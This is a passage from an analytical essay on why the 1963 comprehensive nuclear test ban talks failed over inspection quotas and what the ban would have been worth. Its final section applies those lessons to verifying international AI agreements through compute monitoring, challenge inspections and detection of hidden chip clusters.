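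The Joint Chiefs might also have softened their opposition, as they did with the partial treaty, which they individually opposed in July and supported in August. But a comprehensive treaty offered them much less, and according to the State Department, they had repeated on 22 June that it would have to allow tests below the detection threshold. If they had testified against it, a Senate majority would still have been quite possible, but two-thirds would have been difficult. A reasonable guess is that a treaty with five inspections would have had a 40 percent chance of approval.

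### Three explanations for the failure

There are three main explanations for the failure of the talks on a comprehensive ban. Both governments may have wanted the treaty but been unable to agree on inspection. People who wanted testing to continue may have used inspection as a respectable reason to oppose the ban. Or the two governments may have been close enough to agree until misread signals in late 1962 prevented a deal.

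| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection was the real obstacle | Each government would accept a full ban if it got its way on inspection | Moscow proposed to stop all tests without inspectors; Kennedy sought a full ban with them |
| Inspection was a stand-in for opposition to ending tests | Opponents would reject a full ban however good the inspections were | The Joint Chiefs and Teller wanted small underground tests to stay legal |
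| Misread signals spoiled an agreement | Clearing up the misunderstanding would bring new offers | Khrushchev offered nothing more after Kennedy's explanation in April, and in July withdrew what he had offered |

The first explanation fits Kennedy and Khrushchev best. Both said they wanted a comprehensive ban, and they disagreed mainly about foreign access to Soviet territory. The second fits the Joint Chiefs, much of the Atomic Energy Commission and probably the senators who voted with Tower. They did not block the talks directly, but Kennedy had to worry about what they would do to a treaty, which made it harder for him to offer five inspections.

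The third, the misunderstanding, explains less. It can explain why Khrushchev was so angry in 1963, and perhaps why he would not go back to his colleagues, but it does little to explain the size of the gap, because Soviet leaders had disliked inspection since the 1950s and had already settled on three inspections in 1960. By April it may have been too late to repair the damage, so his failure to make a new offer then does not prove that he would have refused five in December.

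Better evidence would come from the Soviet leadership's discussions in December 1962. If the minutes showed Khrushchev asking for authority to bargain up to five, the misread signals would matter much more. If his colleagues approved three only because they believed the Americans had already agreed to it, then three was probably the limit. Soviet plans for underground testing in 1963 and 1964 would show whether the military had its own reasons to resist a ban. The most useful American document would be one in which the Joint Chiefs named a number of inspections that would have led them to accept a treaty with no threshold. Their papers from the first half of 1963 suggest that no number would have done so.

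### The chance of a treaty at five

If Kennedy had made a firm offer of five inspections in the winter of 1962–63, there might have been a one-in-four chance that Khrushchev would accept, given Thompson's upper limit and Khrushchev's refusal to go above three. If he had accepted, the two sides might have had an even chance of agreeing on the terms, since Khrushchev, having just raised his number, would have wanted the treaty to succeed. The treaty might then have had a 40 percent chance of Senate approval.

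Multiplying these rough guesses gives an estimate of how much a compromise on the number could have achieved. Once both governments had agreed on five, the chance of a ratified treaty would have been 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Including the chance that Khrushchev would refuse, it would have been 5 percent. With much more generous guesses of 50 percent for Khrushchev, 75 percent for the terms and 60 percent for the Senate, the chance rises to 45 percent after agreement on five and about 22 percent overall. A compromise on five inspections could have led to a comprehensive ban, but probably would not have.

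In December, Kennedy might even have done better to accept Khrushchev's offer of three inspections and bargain only over the terms. If this had made Soviet agreement on the number certain and left the chance of settling the terms at 50 percent, the overall chance of a treaty would have exceeded 5 percent as long as the chance of Senate approval was above 10 percent. Kennedy, however, thought there was no chance that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three inspections.

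## Weighing what a comprehensive ban would have been worth

A treaty with poor odds can still be worth pursuing if it would change enough. If the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a comprehensive test ban in the summer of 1963 instead of the partial one, the most obvious difference would have been the number of tests.

### The tests that went underground

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) reproduces a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It gives only annual totals, so the figures below start in January 1964 and omit the underground tests of late 1963.

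| Country | Underground tests, 1964–1996 | Atmospheric tests, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 683 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 494 | 0 |
| Britain | 22 | 0 |
| France | 155 | 46 |
| China | 22 | 23 |

The three countries that negotiated the treaty carried out 1,199 underground tests after 1963, about twice the number of nuclear explosions they had set off before then. Some had civilian purposes. NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, counts 27 American and 116 Soviet "peaceful" explosions over the whole period of testing.

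The public knew of only some of these tests. In April 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told the journalist I. F. Stone that the United States had carried out 210 since the treaty, as he reported in The New York Review of Books. The later count is 275 for 1964 to 1969 alone.

The number of tests a ban would have prevented depends on how long it would have lasted. Under the American terms that the Joint Chiefs of Staff criticised, parties could not have withdrawn for the first three years, so the end of 1966 is a reasonable early date for a collapse.

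| If the ban had lasted until the end of | American tests prevented | Soviet tests prevented | British tests prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 131 | 41 | 3 | 175 |
| 1973 | 389 | 174 | 3 | 566 |
| 1992 | 683 | 494 | 22 | 1,199 |

These totals are upper limits, because they assume that nobody cheated and that no country made up for lost time after the ban ended.

### Weapons that needed the tests

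Underground testing contributed most visibly to the multiple-warhead missile, or MIRV, which can send each of its warheads to a different target. Such a missile needs warheads that are light but powerful. Stone wrote that American designers had used underground tests to perfect MIRVs, anti-missile weapons and devices for getting past an enemy's defences. By 1970 the United States was about to put three warheads on each Minuteman missile and ten on each Poseidon.

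Senator Edward Kennedy said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1973) that in ten years the United States had gone from 1,830 to 5,900 deliverable warheads, and the Soviet Union from 210 to 2,200.

A test ban would not have prevented all of this growth. In August 1963 McNamara told the Senate that the United States had more than 500 missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966. It could probably have armed the added missiles with warhead designs it had already tested. If each carried one warhead, these 1,200 or so missiles would account for a little under a third of the American increase. Engineers could also have kept improving rockets and guidance systems, which they can test without a nuclear explosion.

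A ban also would not have ruled out MIRVs altogether. In 1971 the staff of a Senate arms control subcommittee pointed out that designers could fit a new missile to an existing warhead (report placed in the *Congressional Record* by the subcommittee's chairman, Muskie, 1973). Under a ban, designers would have had to settle for heavier or weaker warheads than further testing would have allowed, and probably for fewer on each missile. In July 1963 McCone wrote that the technology from the latest American tests could produce warheads three to five times as powerful as existing ones, with no increase in weight.

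The Soviet Union was further from having MIRVs than the United States was. McNamara believed the United States was ahead in small, powerful warheads, and by the end of 1970 the United States had carried out 314 underground tests since 1963, against 110 by the Soviet Union. Even in 1973, Senator Kennedy thought a halt to testing would make it far more difficult for the Soviet Union to field a working MIRV. A ban that lasted ten years would therefore probably have delayed both countries' MIRVs and made them less effective, while one that collapsed after three years would mostly have postponed the work.

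Defence officials also argued that without tests they would lose confidence in the weapons they already had. The 1971 staff report found little support for this. The Defense Department could name only five principal cases since the mid-1950s in which fixing a fault in a stockpiled warhead had required a nuclear test. Designers could usually rebuild an ageing warhead to its original specification. A fault in the original design would have been more serious, but the staff thought this very unlikely after so many tests.

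### China, France and India

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons, and called this the greatest possible danger. His officials did not expect a test ban to solve the problem. According to Burr and Montford, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in February that a ban would not be a major obstacle to countries seeking nuclear weapons but would make other measures to stop them more likely to succeed. McNamara told Kennedy that a ban was necessary but not sufficient.

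ACDA hoped that a ban would put pressure on France and China to stop testing early. McCone thought this unrealistic. In the paper he attached to his notes of the February White House meeting, he wrote that French President Charles de Gaulle had announced a weapons programme and would not be deterred. The Chinese had told the British diplomat Harold Caccia the same about their own programme.

McCone was right about both France and China. Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused because he expected any help to come with conditions on how France could use its weapons. China set off its first nuclear explosion on 16 October 1964. Both governments saw the partial treaty as superpower hypocrisy. A comprehensive ban would have weakened that charge, since the superpowers would have had to stop testing too, but American and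 Soviet tests were not the only reason France and China wanted the bomb.

A comprehensive ban might more plausibly have restrained India. In 1961 India won support at the United Nations for a full ban without inspections, and it later joined the partial treaty. Its first test, on 18 May 1974, was underground, which the partial treaty allowed. To carry out that test under a comprehensive ban, India would have had to break the treaty, withdraw from it or find an exception.

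A comprehensive ban might well have made an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which is what India called its 1974 test. In April 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission was asking for a treaty that permitted them. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 17, among members of Committee of Principals*, Seaborg suggested allowing perhaps five or six a year, each of up to about 50 kilotons, without revealing the design of the device. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department pointed out that other countries in the treaty would have the same right, and Wiesner said that such explosions would almost certainly help weapons development. The existing American draft was stricter and would have given the three original parties a veto over peaceful explosions. A ban would have restrained India only if that stricter rule had survived.

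Even then, India might have left the treaty after China's tests. A country can also sometimes build a weapon without testing it first. Israel has never announced a test, although the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* cites strong evidence that it probably carried one out with South Africa in 1979. A comprehensive ban would probably have delayed or complicated one or two weapons programmes, much less than Kennedy hoped for.

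### What the partial treaty achieved on fallout

The partial treaty dealt well with atmospheric testing, the problem that had worried the public most. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 and none after 1963. After that, only France and China tested in the atmosphere, carrying out 69 tests between them, the last in 1980.

The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests probably saved many lives. Burr and Montford cite a study completed in 2001 by two American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

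A comprehensive ban would have reduced fallout only slightly more than the partial ban did. France and China would still have tested in the atmosphere, and underground tests released much less radioactive material, although some did leak. Holding out for a comprehensive ban could also have led to more fallout, since another year of testing like 1962 would have produced more atmospheric explosions than France and China later did in total.

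But the partial treaty ended most fallout, which also removed the main reason for public pressure. Underground tests did not put strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, into children's milk, so the people who had marched against fallout had less reason to care about warhead design. Kimball and Boese describe the loss of public pressure as an unexpected effect of the treaty, and the Senate staff wrote in 1971 that testing had virtually disappeared as a public issue.

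### The risks with and without a treaty

On 17 April 1963, when the Committee of Principals discussed whether a comprehensive ban was still in the American interest, McNamara said the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one. He was comparing the risk that the Soviet Union would cheat on a treaty with the risk of leaving it and every other country free to test as much as they liked.

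McNamara believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of nuclear weapon and that a halt to testing would preserve much of that lead. He repeated the point in August while defending the partial treaty, telling the Senate that confining Soviet tests underground would slow Soviet progress but that a properly inspected comprehensive ban would do so "still better".

In his record of the February conversation with Foster, published by the Office of the Historian, McCone worried that a treaty would stop the United States from improving its weapons without guaranteeing that the Soviet Union would stop as well. The treaty also provided no inspection of laboratories or test sites, so the Soviet Union could secretly prepare a new series of tests and begin it whenever it chose to leave the treaty. The sudden Soviet return to testing in 1961 made this fear reasonable.

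He gave an example of what a secret test series might achieve. The Livermore laboratory believed it had shown that a "fusion bomb" was feasible, and estimated that six or eight more tests would turn it into a weapon of limited effectiveness. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the Soviet Union could secretly develop such weapons and components for anti-missile warheads. If the Soviet Union alone had an effective anti-missile system, they argued, it could put much more pressure on the West.

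The monitoring system of 1963 could have missed six or eight small tests, so this was a real risk. Foster answered that the Soviet government could not know exactly how small an explosion the Americans could detect, so it would have to be extremely cautious. This uncertainty might have deterred a long programme more than a short one.

Secret tests under a comprehensive ban would have been a poor substitute for the underground tests the Soviet Union carried out legally, which averaged 18 a year between 1964 and 1990. Many of those were large enough for instruments abroad to detect, and no government could have hidden a programme of that size. The Soviet Union might have learned something from small secret tests, but it would have had to give up most full-scale tests of new strategic warheads unless it could muffle them in huge cavities.

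McCone's objection about very large weapons was weaker. The partial treaty also preserved the Soviet lead in them, because such large explosions were very difficult to set off underground. McCone himself doubted that such weapons would be useful against protected American missile sites.

Early withdrawal was probably the greatest threat to the value of a ban. China's first test would have come only about 15 months after the signing, and the Joint Chiefs would have had a strong argument for leaving as soon as the treaty allowed it. The United States stayed in the partial treaty throughout the Chinese tests, but that treaty allowed it to keep testing underground, so staying in a comprehensive ban would have required more patience.

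McNamara's comparison looks sound in hindsight. By Senator Kennedy's figures, the United States had almost nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963 and less than three times as many in 1973. Missile production explains much of this change, and testing only part. But ten years of nearly unrestricted underground testing did not stop the American lead from shrinking, even though the United States carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union. A comprehensive ban that lasted a decade would probably have been worth considerably more than the partial treaty, mainly because it would have slowed the development of new warheads. A ban that failed in 1966 might have been worth little more than the partial treaty, and a bitter collapse could have revived atmospheric testing.

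### From 1963 to the treaty of 1996

The two governments kept their basic positions on inspection for years after the partial treaty. The Soviet Union returned to its claim that national means of detection were enough. According to the 1971 staff report, the United States still wanted seven inspections. By then Canada had openly broken with Washington on the issue and was asking it to remove the difficulties the demand caused.

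In 1974 the superpowers agreed on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. That was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, so the treaty did not prevent much weapons development. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that even this treaty spent years in the Senate while Americans argued about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own, but the United States continued, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

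The end of the Cold War changed this. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations, which began in Geneva the following January (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The Geneva conference needed consensus to adopt a text and failed to reach it in August 1996. The General Assembly adopted the treaty instead, and it opened for signature on 24 September.

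The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Its monitoring system will have 321 stations when complete. Of these, 170 are seismic, which is coincidentally about the number of control posts that the experts proposed in 1958. The others detect sound waves in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. All member countries can use the data, which should prevent a repeat of the secret American earthquake estimates of 1959.

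The treaty has no inspection quota. Any party can ask for an inspection, using data from the monitoring system, its own intelligence or both. An Executive Council of 51 countries then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour. If they do, the accused country has to admit the team. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, twice the area in the American offer of 1963. They can stay for up to 60 days, and for up to 70 more if a majority of the council approves. They need a separate vote to drill.

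This reverses the bargain of 1959, in which the Soviet Union gave up its veto over individual inspections in return for a small fixed number. Under the 1996 treaty, no single country has a veto, and the number of inspections can rise if there are more suspicious events. But each inspection needs 30 votes on the council, so an accused country can avoid one if enough members oppose the inspection or abstain. Under the American proposal of 1963, the United States could have sent a team up to seven times a year without any other country's support. The 1996 rule is better suited to a treaty with many members and few unexplained events. In 1963, there were dozens of such events a year, and most countries either belonged to an alliance or were unwilling to take sides, so winning 30 votes for each inspection would have been difficult.

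Nobody has been able to try the procedure on a real case, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over whether monitoring could be good enough. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Tonga had become the 179th country to ratify, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

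### The testing debate in 2025 and 2026

The treaty has nevertheless coincided with a large drop in testing. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring system, told the General Assembly that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

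It is hard to say how much of the drop the treaty caused, because the Cold War was over and the older nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from their earlier tests. But the three decades show that several rival governments can go a long time without openly testing, even when nobody has the legal right to inspect them.

That restraint is now under strain. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* reports that the Trump administration will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty, and that in October 2025 Trump suggested he would order American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia also threatened to resume testing. In April 2026 Floyd warned that if one country tested, others would follow, in a spiral that might never stop (Newsday, 2026).

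Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found specialists making an argument much like McNamara's. They expected that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would have a chance to catch up with American knowledge. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country, so it has the most to lose from a new round of testing that everyone learns from.

Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) discusses current suspicions that some countries are carrying out nuclear tests so small that outsiders can hardly detect them. American officials have accused China of such testing. A briefing from the VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, proposed that the nuclear powers consult one another about activity at their old test sites to help resolve such claims (VCDNP, 2026).

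On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The agency said the experiment would make low-yield nuclear tests easier to detect (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion. American scientists were still working on the problem that Albert Latter had raised in 1959.

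### Whether the 1963 demand was excessive or only early

The Soviet government insisted in 1963 that instruments outside a country were enough to police a ban on underground tests. Seismologists later came much closer to making this true. In 1971 the geophysicist James Brune told Muskie's subcommittee that seismologists could in theory distinguish earthquakes from explosions down to about magnitude 4.0, if governments built a new network with existing instruments. In 1963 the Americans had expected that to be roughly the smallest event they could detect, whether or not they could identify it.

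Two years later Muskie concluded that on-site inspections added very little. He thought they were useful only for explosions between about one kiloton and a few kilotons, because instruments might not record smaller ones and seismologists could identify larger ones without a visit. Strategic weapons were at least ten times as powerful as explosions in that range. The Nixon administration was more cautious. It agreed that identification was possible below magnitude 4.5 but would not name a lower limit, and it still worried about weak signals, misleading ones and deliberate evasion.

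Seismic monitoring has improved even more since then. When a scientist suggested that North Korea had carried out two small tests in 2010, researchers at Columbia University checked the seismic records and found that no unmuffled explosion there could have exceeded one ton, a thousandth of a kiloton.

None of this makes the Soviet claim correct for 1963. Even Foster, whose count was among the lowest in Washington, expected 40 or 50 unidentified Soviet events a year, and the methods that would have identified most of them did not yet exist. Some of the later progress may have depended on the failure to agree. The hundreds of underground tests after 1963 gave seismologists many explosions to study, whereas the experts of 1958 had only one. Under a comprehensive ban, seismologists would have had to learn more from earthquakes and chemical explosions, which would probably have taken longer.

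The Americans' demand for some inspections was reasonable at the time. The case for insisting on seven was weaker, and their later position weakens it further. They had justified lowering their demand in 1963 by pointing to better seismology, yet they still wanted seven in 1971, after eight more years of progress. If the number had depended on how many seismic events nobody could identify, it should have fallen again.

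A treaty could have started with a higher inspection quota and reduced it as identification of seismic events improved. The three years in which no party could withdraw would have been a natural period for a first review. A falling quota would have given the Soviet Union a reason to share seismic data and accept black boxes, since both would have reduced the number of inspections. This arrangement would not have satisfied the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing below the detection threshold, and would have required Khrushchev to accept more than three visits at the start.

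## Applying the case to inspection under an AI agreement

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty raise many of the questions that the negotiators of 1963 failed to settle. Daley (2026) begins *Proving the Negative* with the gap between three inspections and seven, and recommends that anyone designing such limits study the episode. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is mostly right, although the American number was originally calculated as one fifth of a count of earthquakes.

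Other papers use the history more briefly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Soviet objections to show that inspections can block an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions the partial treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify.

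Most of these proposals focus on computing power. Companies train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Outsiders can monitor chips, buildings and electricity use more easily than ideas.

### What inspectors would do

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would ban large training runs. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Monitoring would be continuous, using inspectors, cameras and power measurements. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs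 in writing.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. Any country could request one, usually on the basis of intelligence, chip sales records, unusual power use or a whistleblower's report. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to approve it. The host would then have 24 hours to admit the team. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these visits a year.

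The draft combines a quota with a veto, although the Soviet Union offered in 1959 to accept a quota in place of the veto. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, China could refuse the inspection. A refusal would look bad, and the draft allows other countries to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. But a quota of 20 inspections is of little use if the suspected country can block all of them. The draft would be stronger if council members could not vote on inspections of their own territory. With only two members, that would amount to the American proposal of 1963 with a larger quota.

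*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on visits. It describes six largely independent ways to check on the use of thousands of chips: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the evidence is ambiguous, the inspecting side could ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the other side to pause a cluster. These options would have been useful in 1963, when the main choice was between using up an inspection and doing nothing.

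Daley considers a more modest agreement that would let the United States and China keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs in advance. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation.

All three plans rely mainly on remote evidence or continuous monitoring. Drawing on past treaties, Uppsala University (2026) likewise recommends continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as a backstop. It found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. But an agreement between two rivals might not use an international institution. In the treaties that Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers, 58 of the 61 bilateral verification mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each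 other.

Inspection visits could begin before the more advanced verification methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could already count chips and install cameras, while most technical methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

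Kennedy and Khrushchev had both accepted inspections in principle before they argued about the number. The American and Chinese governments have not got that far on AI. In September 2026 they promised to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither promise involves inspection. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore what the two countries could verify together.

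### Defining the violation

An AI agreement could prohibit an event, as a test ban does, by banning any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that specify such a limit. Their limits range from 10^24 operations to 10^27, a thousand times as many. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

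The limit determines how large a secret cluster would have to be. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could carry out 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. If larger clusters were equally efficient, they would reach the proposed limits in roughly these times:

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
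| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Under the lowest limit, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run before inspectors got permission to visit. Under the highest, the same cluster would need about three years, so a government that wanted to finish sooner would have to build a much larger one, which would be easier to find. A high limit is easier to police but allows more powerful models. The Americans faced a similar trade-off in 1960, when they proposed exempting underground tests too small to monitor.

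Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by banning the undeclared cluster as well as the training run. The cluster exists before training starts and probably stays in place afterwards, so inspectors do not have to arrive during the run. A violation would also be easier to prove, because inspectors under an AI agreement would have to find a room full of chips, whereas a team in 1963 might have had to drill for radioactive debris.

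### Counting the suspicious buildings

In an AI agreement, the equivalent of an unidentified seismic event is an undeclared building that might contain a large computing cluster. As with earthquakes, the number of suspicious cases rises quickly as inspectors try to detect smaller violations.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

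Power records have a similar limit. AI data centres use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Inspectors could mistake these facilities' power use for that of an AI data centre, just as seismologists could mistake an earthquake for an underground nuclear test.

A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. It was probably too low even then, and companies have built many more since. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000. Lowering the size limit by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the number of data centres by at least seven and perhaps as much as ninety. Lowering the limit from magnitude 4.75 to 4.0 multiplied the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes by only about four in the corrected figures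 of 1962.

These counts cover all data centres, not just suspicious ones. Governments would declare most of the large ones, and chip records would help identify the rest. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips, although nobody has shown that any exist.

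The two sides should make this count together, so that neither has to trust the other's secret figures, as the Americans expected the Soviet side to do in 1959. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to positions, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. A similar group for AI would have to work much faster.

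### What a given number of visits would catch

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has declared its large data centres, but that 60 other buildings use enough electricity to run 10,000 AI chips, and one of them contains that many. Inspectors choose buildings at random, and if they visit the right one, they have a 90 percent chance of recognising the chips before the host can remove or disguise them.

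With only one hidden cluster, the sampling formula used for the 1963 example becomes very simple. If N is the number of suspicious buildings and n is the number of visits, and n is not greater than N, the chance of exposure is:

0.9 × n / N

The table also shows what would happen if remote evidence cut the list to 15 buildings, or if the agreement covered clusters as small as 1,000 chips and the list grew to 600.

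| Visits a year | 15 buildings | 60 buildings | 600 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 42% | 10.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

With 20 visits, the limit in the draft treaty, a government hiding a cluster among 60 buildings would have a 70 percent chance of going undetected for the year. Seven visits to buildings on the shorter list would be more effective than 20 to buildings on the original one. Negotiators would therefore gain more from better chip records and power data than from a few extra visits, provided that the evidence did not lead them to remove the building containing the cluster from the list. If the agreement covered very small clusters, no plausible quota would be enough by itself.

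A cheater could also divide the 10,000 chips among ten small buildings on the list of 600. If finding one part exposed the whole project, 20 visits would have about a 26 percent chance of success, not much less than the 30 percent for a single large cluster among 60 buildings. The chances are similar because the list is ten times as long but includes ten times as many sites to find. ACDA used the same reasoning when it argued that a long series of tests would be easier to catch. Dividing the cluster would still help the cheater, because satellites and power records could no longer shorten the list very much.

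Inspectors of data centres have one advantage in timing, because a data centre stays where it is, while an earthquake is over in minutes. If nobody moved the chips, 20 visits a year would cover all 60 buildings in three years, though a large training run could finish long before the third year. The owner might try to move the chips when an inspection seemed likely, so the draft treaty allows officials to watch the site and search departing vehicles during the 24 hours before the team enters.

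Sampling works much better inside a declared data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. If one server in 20 had been tampered with, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered server. Inspectors could check 60 servers in a single visit, whereas inspecting 60 buildings would use up three years' quota.

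A government that wanted to cheat would notice this difference. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator can choose the easiest route. In this example, catching 95 percent of violations at declared sites would do little good if a hidden cluster had a 70 percent chance of escaping notice.

Whether a 30 percent chance of exposure would deter cheating depends on the stakes. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which deals with inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads, repeats a principle familiar from 1963, that inspections work partly by making violators risk discovery. By the earlier calculation, a 30 percent risk deters cheating if a violator would lose a little over twice as much from exposure as it would gain from success. But this assumes that other countries could still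 punish the violator after a discovery, and they might not dare to if the secret project had already produced a decisive military or economic advantage.

### Protecting model weights and other secrets

An inspector in 1963 might have noticed a missile base on the way to the site of an earthquake. In a data centre, some of the most valuable secrets are on the machines inspectors come to check. A model's weights, for example, are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model.

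Inspectors at an undeclared site would only have to establish whether the building contained a large number of AI chips, which they could do without connecting to the chips or seeing any model weights. The host could require them to leave their electronics outside, then let them walk through the halls and count the machines. This should make challenge inspections less intrusive than many officials fear, though a military site would still be a problem.

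At a declared site, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, and it is much harder to do that without also learning what the owner wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest running agreed tests on computers that both sides trust, which would report little more than a pass or a fail. Chipmakers already sell versions of some of the necessary security features, but a capable government could probably break the current ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that does not require inspectors to read any code. It would limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

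Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a facility. Sensitive sites could use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. These limits are sensible, but they bring back the problem of closed defence sites, because a government could run forbidden training in the data centre it had declared most sensitive. A secure automated check would have to replace the missing inspectors. Where the treaty body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the draft would require their owners to switch them off.

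Daley also worries that even modest reports can reveal a lot when combined. Regular totals of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Governments would also have to consider what better AI could later infer from data they hand over today. Tsarapkin's complaint about spying would be stronger against AI inspections than it was in 1963. Daley would therefore let the inspected country check what the monitors had collected and kept, but admits that nobody knows whether this could work against a determined government.

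### A partial agreement or a complete one

Scher and colleagues consider a gradual start in which countries would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days. They compare this to leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, but warn that it would give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

The comparison is limited because the partial treaty could do without inspectors, while even an AI agreement covering only large training runs would need some access to the sites. A satellite can find a very large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A treaty that needed no access would have to limit something visible from outside, such as the size of data centres, which would also restrict a great deal of harmless computing.

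A partial agreement could also push development into whatever it left out, as the 1963 treaty moved testing underground. Researchers might concentrate on better algorithms, for example. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, far too few for a satellite to find.

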